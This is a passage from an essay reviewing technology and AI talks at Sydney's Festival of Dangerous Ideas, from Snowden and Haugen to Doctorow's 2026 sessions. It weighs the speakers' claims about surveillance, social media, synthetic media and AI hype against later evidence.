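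The two then shared a session, chaired by Marc Fennell. The university called it "Privacy is over", but the Festival of Dangerous Ideas website lists it as "Privacy is Selfish". The argument for that title is that pooled data can cure diseases, control epidemics and clear traffic, so people who withhold theirs let others die. UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Privacy is over* makes this case but qualifies it with "Or so the argument goes…". That case has real weight in medical research, although a hospital can often learn what it needs without knowing whose records it is using. It hardly justifies an advertising company keeping the same records.

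Stephens-Davidowitz doubted that big data had made manipulation new. In his solo talk, quoted in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Everybody lies (except the internet)*, he pointed out that Hitler had managed with propaganda. Tufekci's remark in the joint session can serve as an answer. She said politicians and corporations had always wanted to target people, but now they could do it "cheaply, easily and at scale". Cheap targeting matters because a message shown to a few thousand people may never reach anyone who would dispute it, whereas anybody who hears a broadcast can contradict it.

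Stephens-Davidowitz's visit also got some attention outside the festival, including a podcast interview with The Conversation. Like the previews, the interview let him explain his method but wasn't a review of what he said on the island.

### Snowden online and an AI trained on the festival

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who revealed mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, was due to headline the 2020 festival before the pandemic forced it online. The organisers kept him for one of three talks streamed that September and October. He spoke from Moscow on 24 September in an interview with Simon Longstaff, and tickets cost $15, compared with $10 for each of the other talks, according to Time Out's *FODI Digital*. The organisers advertised that the series would include live questions from viewers, as Eventfinda (2020) noted.

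The session, "Surveillance States", was about whether people have more to fear from their own governments than from any outside threat. The Ethics Centre's *FODI Festival* (2020) also raised the possibility that their liberties were already lost. Snowden argued that mass surveillance had never been about safety. "It's about power," he said, according to Central News (2020). An American appeals court had ruled that month that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was unlawful, and he wanted to know why no official had been penalised for it. This was his strongest point, because a law does little to restrain officials who can break it without consequence.

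Central News led with his attack on COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app. He wrongly said that it turned on all of a phone's sensors and reported the information to the authorities without the owner's knowledge. The app used Bluetooth to log other phones nearby, and the log stayed on the phone unless its owner tested positive and agreed to upload it. He was closer to right in doubting that such tracing would help to end the pandemic. By the time the government scrapped the app in 2022, it had found only two cases that human contact tracers had missed.

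Snowden also accused the Australian government of waging war on the press and warned that a conviction of Julian Assange would expose every other journalist to prosecution for espionage. Central News noted that he had earned about $1.2 million from appearances like this one.

For the podcast *The In-Between*, recorded in 2021, Mossop paired Walsh with Joanna Bourke, a historian of violence, to discuss what it means to be human and, again for Walsh, autonomous weapons. Bourke's field was relevant to Walsh's question about who answers for a machine's killing, because armies have long spread responsibility for killing among the people who give orders, build weapons and fire them. Play Podcasts' episode list for *Festival of Dangerous Ideas* dates the episode to 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Drones soon became central to that war. Russia later banned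 Walsh from the country indefinitely because of his campaigning on AI.

Each conversation in the series came with a short artistic response. For this one the producers made "Semi-Autonomous", a five-minute piece in which an AI trained on festival transcripts talks with a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, about violence, conspiracy theories and being human. The Ethics Centre published an explanation of how they made it. The producers used a simplified version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on millions of web pages to predict the next word in a text and released in 2019. The programmer Max Woolf had made the simplified version and written a tutorial for beginners. The producers ran it on Google Colab, a free service that provides computing power through a web browser.

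GPT-2 already has a rough command of English, and the extra training on transcripts adjusts the numbers inside it so that words and phrases typical of festival speakers become more likely. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The piece's statements about humanity therefore reflect how people talk at the festival, rather than a view held by the AI. GPT-2's writing also tended to become incoherent after a few sentences, so five minutes was probably about as much as an audience would want.

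### Facebook from the inside

Two critics of social media spoke at Carriageworks on the afternoon of 17 September 2022. One was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had worked on misinformation. In 2021 she released tens of thousands of the company's internal documents and testified to the United States Senate. According to the festival's *Unmasking Facebook*, her session of the same name would give an inside view of the company, including her discovery that human traffickers were using the platform in Ethiopia.

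Haugen argued that Facebook gave "the most reach to the most extreme ideas" because of a series of decisions it made for business reasons. The Ethics Centre's *5 things we learnt from The Festival of Dangerous Ideas 2022* (2022) listed this as the first of its five lessons. The leaked documents describe one such decision, a 2018 change to the feed that favoured posts that drew comments and shares. Facebook's own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage, since people comment on what makes them angry. Haugen wanted humans involved in deciding where the platform directs attention, because a computer that ranks posts by clicks will favour extreme ones.

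Facebook vigorously denied putting profit before people and pointed to the staff and research it devoted to safety. Its complaint about some of the coverage was fair. The most famous leaked finding, that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, was about girls who already had body image problems, and it relied on their own reports. But Facebook had done the research itself and kept it from the public, which is hard to explain if it thought the findings were harmless.

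Haugen had spoken at UNSW the day before about how the law could hold such companies to account. Only students, staff, alumni and invited guests could attend, according to UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Facebook Whistleblower* (2022). The festival released a recording of her main talk in 2023.

### Kevin Roose and the algorithm that likes Jimmy Buffett

Two hours after Haugen, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spoke, with Walsh as host and tickets at $35. The transcript in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Caught in a Web* makes this the best documented technology session of these years. Roose had spent years reporting on people who became extremists online, but he now thought it was too obvious that this happened for it to count as a dangerous idea. His dangerous idea was that the internet had changed everyone. He said Spotify had turned him into a Jimmy Buffett fan with a Hawaiian shirt.

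His best evidence was an experiment at the University of Minnesota. Researchers gave students a list of songs with star ratings and asked how much they would pay for each song. The researchers said the ratings were personalised, but had manipulated them. They then made the students listen to each song in full, expecting them to form their own opinions. The students still offered more for the songs with more stars.

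Roose concluded that people trust the algorithm more than themselves. The experiment shows only that a rating shifts people's judgement, though that is enough for a company to influence what they choose. Roose borrowed the term "corrupt personalisation" from the researcher Christian Sandvig for recommendations that benefit the seller but are presented as the customer's own taste. He imagined a smart thermostat that turns the heat down slightly at night because its maker has a deal with a blanket company.

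He also warned that the machines were improving quickly. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could rewrite *Romeo and Juliet* in the style of Edgar Allan Poe, and new programs could make pictures from a sentence. Roose expected an era of synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. Two neighbours would read different reports of the war in Ukraine, each written on demand to suit the reader. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks later. Newspapers still mostly print one version of a story, but people who ask a chatbot about the news now each get a differently worded answer.

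He advised people to write down the choices they make in a day and work out which are really theirs, put some inconvenience back into their routines, and practise skills that machines lack, such as empathy and moral courage. He had switched off the Gmail feature that finishes his sentences. The advice is sensible for someone with time to follow it, but it leaves individuals to resist companies that employ experts in persuasion.

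Walsh pressed him on this, asking whether governments should ban targeted political advertising, perhaps allowing campaigns to select voters only by age and electorate. Roose preferred a minimum audience, so that a campaign could target 15,000 people but not 15, and said he didn't generally put regulation first because technology moved too fast for it. Walsh also thought that any algorithm given only likes and clicks as data would eventually promote extreme content. Roose replied that a platform could ask people six months later whether a video had left them better off. Walsh had the stronger argument, because Roose's proposal would work only by adding the kind of information that Walsh said was missing.

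Roose put more hope in competition. He wouldn't bet on Facebook lasting another ten years, and he admired BeReal, an app that let people post once a day without filters. BeReal soon faded, and Facebook still has billions of users.

The audience's questions were at least as sharp as Walsh's. One person pointed out that knowing yourself is easier for adults who grew up before the internet than for a child given a smartphone at four. Roose recommended teaching empathy and cooperation early, as technologists in Silicon Valley did with their own children. Another person asked about pornography, a subject the festival returned to in 2026, and Roose admitted he had no real answer. A third asked why he kept blaming machines when companies build them for profit. Roose accepted the point and said that every "machine" in his talk should carry an asterisk to show that humans had created it "for mostly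 commercial ends".

Australia has since chosen to regulate young people's use of social media rather than rely on their self-knowledge. In December 2025 it began barring children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms.

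## Synthetic media and the dispute over belief in AI, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, the American psychologist Jean Twenge told the festival that smartphones were doing serious harm to teenagers. Australia's parliament passed the law behind the under-16 ban three months later. Toby Walsh spoke the same morning as Twenge, about the flood of AI-made text and pictures he expected. In 2026 he was on the programme again, for a panel with Cory Doctorow on whether belief in AI is more dangerous than AI itself.

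### Twenge on smartphones

Verity Firth, a former state education minister, chaired Twenge's 75-minute talk on 24 August 2024, which the organisers called *The Machines Killing Our Kids*. According to The Ethics Centre's *6 dangerous ideas from FODI 2024*, Twenge drew on millions of survey responses to argue that, since smartphones spread, teenagers have become much more likely to show symptoms of depression, and that they sleep less and see their friends less. The UNSW Centre for Ideas' notice, *Machines killing our kids*, adds that suicide rates among young women have risen sharply across the English-speaking countries, and that Twenge thinks the smartphone stands out among the possible causes.

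The main scientific objection is that two things can rise together without one causing the other. A depressed teenager may spend longer on the phone because of the depression. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. Twenge has replied that lumping all screen time together hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls.

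The problem has appeared in several countries, which helps her case because it rules out purely American causes. But smartphones reached rich non-English-speaking countries at about the same time, and suicide among young women has not risen as consistently there. Her evidence is a good reason to try restrictions, but it doesn't justify the word "killing". Australia's ban may eventually provide a better test than the surveys, since it changed the rules for one age group on a known date.

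Twenge also joined a festival panel, chaired by Natasha Mitchell, on whether social media spreads distress, helps young people find support, or does both. The description in Chartable's *ADHD, autism, depression* raises the possibility that greater awareness explains part of the rise in ADHD and autism diagnoses.

### Walsh's Ministry of AI

Walsh's talk, *Ministry of AI*, was part of *The Inhuman Condition*, an hour of short talks by four UNSW academics. He took the title from the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, which produces lies. Walsh argued that chatbots can't lie, because a liar has to know what is true. Chatbots learn from internet text that nobody has sorted into truth and conspiracy theory, and they give the most probable answer.

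Walsh's example was the number of Bs in "bananas". He said ChatGPT would answer two or three because people who struggle to spell the word write about its As and Ns, not its B. A more common explanation is that language models process text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. Walsh also complained, wrongly, that ChatGPT has the whole answer at once and types it slowly to seem thoughtful. Such models produce their answers a piece at a time, as GPT-2 did in the festival's own AI piece. He had a better case when he complained that OpenAI could have shown users how confident the model was in each answer.

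He predicted that people would look back on 2024 as the internet's golden age, when humans made 99% of the content and bots made 1%. He said those proportions would reverse in the very near future.

He seems to have been wrong about both figures, at least for articles. The marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of English-language articles through AI-detection software and estimated that AI was writing 35.9% of new ones a year after ChatGPT's release. The share reached 48% a year later and has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). AI was therefore probably writing more than a third of new articles when Walsh spoke.

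Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a sample of webpages from June 2026. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reported a 35% share in a July sample for pages published since ChatGPT's launch. Older pages lower the share for the web as a whole. Detectors make mistakes, and many writers now mix their own sentences with AI-generated ones. The counts also leave out pictures and sound, and they give an article that nobody opens the same weight as a newspaper's front page, so they are a poor guide to what people see and hear.

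Walsh's remedy was the digital watermark. Every photo, video or recording would carry a record of where it came from and how people had edited it, and the viewer's device would check the record and show a tick. Browsers already check a certificate in a similar way to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Walsh wanted to keep the records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers so that nobody can quietly alter an old entry. To resist tampering, the system would have to be part of the hardware, so everyone would need a new phone. Walsh expected truth to be scarce for "the next decade or so".

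Some of those phones now exist. Google's Pixel 10, released in August 2025, attaches a signed record to the photos its camera app takes. The record follows Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others developed, which relies on certificates rather than a blockchain. Google also watermarks its AI models' output in the narrower sense, by adding faint patterns to the pixels or sound.

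But social media sites often strip the signed record from uploaded pictures, most older phones never make one, and anyone can download an AI model that adds no watermark. A picture without a tick could be a forgery or a snapshot from an old phone. The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give existing systems more time. Walsh's estimate of a decade looks about right. Even a perfect record would show only where a picture came from, since a new phone can take a genuine photo of a fake picture.

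### "The Last Humans"

The organisers scheduled "The Last Humans", a one-hour panel, for the evening of Saturday 22 August 2026. The billed speakers were Doctorow, Walsh and Eleanor Gammell, who hosts roundtables on what it means to be human in the age of AI. Aubrey Blanche, a director at The Ethics Centre who had spent more than 13 years in technology companies, was to chair. Tickets cost $39. The panel's listing showed it as sold out by 10 August, although a notice on the page for Doctorow's solo talk, *Enshittification*, still advertised seats a day later.

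There seems to be no public recording or review of the panel, so the speakers' positions have to come from their books, interviews and other talks.

In its listing for *The Last Humans*, the festival asks whether AI systems are intelligent or whether people are mistaking "statistical prediction for understanding". It also asks whether AI is just giving institutions another reason to cut costs and jobs. Belief in AI could be a threat because a manager who thinks a chatbot can do an accountant's work may dismiss the accountant, even if the chatbot turns out to be useless. Other dangers don't depend on belief. A program that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if everybody at the hospital thinks AI is a fad. Evidence for one threat doesn't count against the other, so nobody has to choose between them, although the panel's question is framed as a choice.

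Doctorow comes closest to answering yes, while Walsh probably agreed with only half of it. In *6 things you need to know about AI with Toby Walsh*, from a Sydney Writers' Festival event, he said, "Computers now match and well exceed human intelligence." His latest book, *God AI*, is about what to expect when machines outsmart people. But in 2024 he had called chatbots' false statements "bullshit" and ChatGPT the perfect mansplainer. These views are compatible if a machine can be both brilliant and unreliable, but Walsh is then worried both about people who trust AI too much and about people who underestimate it.

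Doctorow and Walsh agree that the future is open. The listing quotes Doctorow as saying that nothing about the technology determines how people must use it, which is very close to the "societal determinism" Walsh argued for in 2018.

Gammell's views are harder to infer. She is an associate of the AI Psychological Research Coalition and runs a Sydney space where people gather to make sense of the present moment. That suggests an interest in how AI changes people's sense of themselves, which could matter even if the machines understand nothing, but it doesn't show how she would have answered the panel's question.

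### From enshittification to the reverse centaur

Doctorow's argument about AI grew out of his argument about platforms, which he presented the next day in a solo session chaired by the journalist Kirsten Drysdale. The AU Review's reviewer, who attended, described the three stages of enshittification. A platform first treats its users well, and they get locked in because their friends are there too. The company then makes the platform worse for users to please advertisers. Finally, it makes the platform worse for advertisers too, and investors take what is left. Doctorow called Facebook the worst offender.

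Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. Doctorow argued that this works only when people have real alternatives, so staying on Facebook is not necessarily evidence that they like it. He said that when Apple began asking iPhone owners in 2021 whether apps could track them, 96% refused. That figure matches early American counts. Later counts found fewer refusals, but most people who were asked still refused.

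He also described apps that hire American nurses by the shift. Before making an offer, the apps buy information about a nurse's debts, and they offer less to nurses who owe more, on the assumption that they are desperate. The Ethics Centre included this among its lessons from the festival. Neither account names an app, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is.

In Doctorow's argument, AI is another tool for the stronger side of a bargain. He uses "centaur" for a person who chooses a machine as an assistant, such as a writer with a spell-checker. A "reverse centaur" is a worker who assists a machine, doing whatever it can't do, at its pace. Vancouver Writers Fest's *Cory Doctorow on Life After AI* (2026) gives as examples delivery drivers and warehouse staff who can't take toilet breaks. A spell-checker can also turn a writer into a reverse centaur. In an interview with the ABC, reprinted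 as *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), he imagined an editor who dismisses the sub-editor because the writer now has a spell-checker, then blames the writer for the typos. A company with few competitors can get away with this because its customers have no better alternative.

Checking a machine's work is also harder than it sounds. In McGuirk's *Cory Doctorow* (2026), an interview in the British magazine Red Pepper, Doctorow said that a language model's errors look very much like correct answers, and that people who only supervise gradually lose the skill of spotting them. Aviation researchers have long worried about the same loss of skill in pilots who rely on autopilot.

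He told the ABC that workers should distinguish an AI that can do their job from a salesman who convinces their boss that it can. He thinks it is reasonable to fear the salesman, but that people who say they fear the machine are helping the salesman make the sale. In the Red Pepper interview, he said warnings about an all-powerful AI also add to the hype that helps companies raise money.

The last part of Doctorow's argument is financial. He explained at Harvard in September 2026 that investors pay 10 to 20 times annual earnings for a mature company and about twice as much for one they expect to grow (Larkin, 2026, *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*). Technology companies therefore need a new market to promise, and AI is the latest after cryptocurrency and the metaverse. In a 2025 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Doctorow described the promise as a boss replacing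 a worker with AI, keeping half the salary and giving the AI company the other half. James Ball, discussing the book in The New World, noted that the biggest technology companies would still be profitable if investors stopped believing in further growth, but would be worth much less.

Doctorow told the Harvard audience that AI was "the money-losingest thing the human race has ever done". He also admitted that the latest models can do "super-cool, interesting" things, such as finding and transcribing a half-remembered quotation from a podcast. He called his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published that June, his greatest literary blunder, because he had hoped to dismiss the panic about AI but ended up having more anxious conversations about it.

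### Is AI overpriced, and does it work?

The word "bubble" suggests both that shares are overpriced and that the product may not work. But share prices can crash even when the technology is useful, as happened with internet companies around 2000. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value, yet the internet went on to do most of what investors had hoped.

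Share prices in the months after the festival gave Doctorow some support. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and another fall on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly lower than a month before. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about returns on AI spending, but also about whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

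A 12% fall is a correction rather than a burst bubble. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that Anthropic, which went public during this period, was trading about 45% above its offer price on 4 December. AI shares could still be far too expensive even if AI works, because companies may struggle to charge much for a model if a free equivalent arrives a few months later. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was only about three months behind the best ones on sale.

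Doctorow is much less convincing on the technology. He told the ABC it was impossible for a "word-guessing program" to become superintelligent by learning more words. He said a spouse would have some idea why their partner had suddenly asked for a divorce, whereas a chatbot only predicts that the future will resemble the past. In the Red Pepper interview, he described AI's output as the statistically average answer.

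Two mathematical results from 2026 don't fit that description. In July Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about an example that the AI model Fable had helped to find. The example disproves, in three or more dimensions, a decades-old conjecture about when a set of polynomial equations can be run backwards. Tao noted that it is very quick to check and that brute force would almost certainly not have found it. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps, as Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a program that repeated the average opinion would have given the wrong answer.

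One reason is that guessing words is only the first stage of training. Developers then have a model attempt problems with checkable answers and strengthen whatever led to the right ones, which can take it beyond the text it learned from. Mathematicians can use its proofs whether or not it understands them in the way a spouse understands a marriage.

Doctorow's warnings hold up better in jobs without a proof checker, which is most of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. Judging the results still took expertise, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both.

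But his advice not to fear the machine itself has dated. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff found that about 70% of 268 early-career mathematicians said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen within a couple of months. A salesman is unlikely to have persuaded them of this. Such fears may help companies raise money, but that matters little to the mathematicians' argument or to the extinction argument of 2014, because a warning can be correct even if it is useful to a company.

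### Manipulation, pornography and a live feed

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. She spoke on the Sunday afternoon in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*. The broadcaster Hamish Macdonald chaired the session, which The Curb listed as sold out by opening day. Ressa argued that platforms designed to keep people scrolling let lies spread faster than facts, and that AI makes this worse by crowding out trusted human sources.

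The Ethics Centre put Ressa's argument first among its five lessons, including the claim that data show Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Rodrigo Duterte probably wouldn't have won without algorithms boosting them. But data on how far a post travelled don't show how its readers would have voted without it. Ressa wanted people to leave the big platforms for "public interest tech" such as Rappler, the news site she runs. Four hours earlier, Doctorow had told his audience that "shopping isn't politics" and that they should join a union or a digital rights group. His account of lock-in suggests why her plan is difficult, since people can't easily leave a platform until their friends do.

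Synthetic media was also the subject of *Porn Without People*, a panel on the Saturday with the sex worker and writer Tilly Lawless, the psychologist Dan Miller, the philosopher Patrick Stokes and the social media researcher Emily van der Nagel. Blanche also chaired this panel. The festival's listing promised fantasies "built from code" and asked what happens when the industry no longer needs people. In July it showed tickets selling fast. The panel's subtitle, "The end of consent", could mean either that nobody is left to harm or that nobody is asked for consent.

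Image generators learn from pictures of real people, and a pornographic deepfake puts a real person's face on an invented body, usually without permission. Pornography of wholly invented adults raises the question from the 2018 sex-robot panel of whether a substitute replaces harmful behaviour or serves as practice for it. There seems to be no published account of how the four speakers answered.

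The performance *FAKE*, by Mark Haslam and his company kdmindustries, exposed audiences to the material that Ressa and Walsh had warned about. Surrounded by screens and drum and bass, they encountered a mix of scams, conspiracy theories, breaking news and AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. (Walsh had objected to the word "hallucination" because it implies that the machine has some idea of reality.) Software pulled posts from 4chan, Reddit and TikTok during the show, and audience members could add their own. Haslam said before a 2024 run in Perth that this created a new work every night, according to BroadwayWorld's *FAKE Comes to Goodwill Club at The Rechabite in Perth* (2024). With material added during the show, the organisers couldn't know in advance what would appear. They admitted only adults, warned of violence, sexual exploitation and hate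 speech, and provided a quiet room. The festival's calendar listed one performance at 7 pm on the Saturday, the same time as "The Last Humans".
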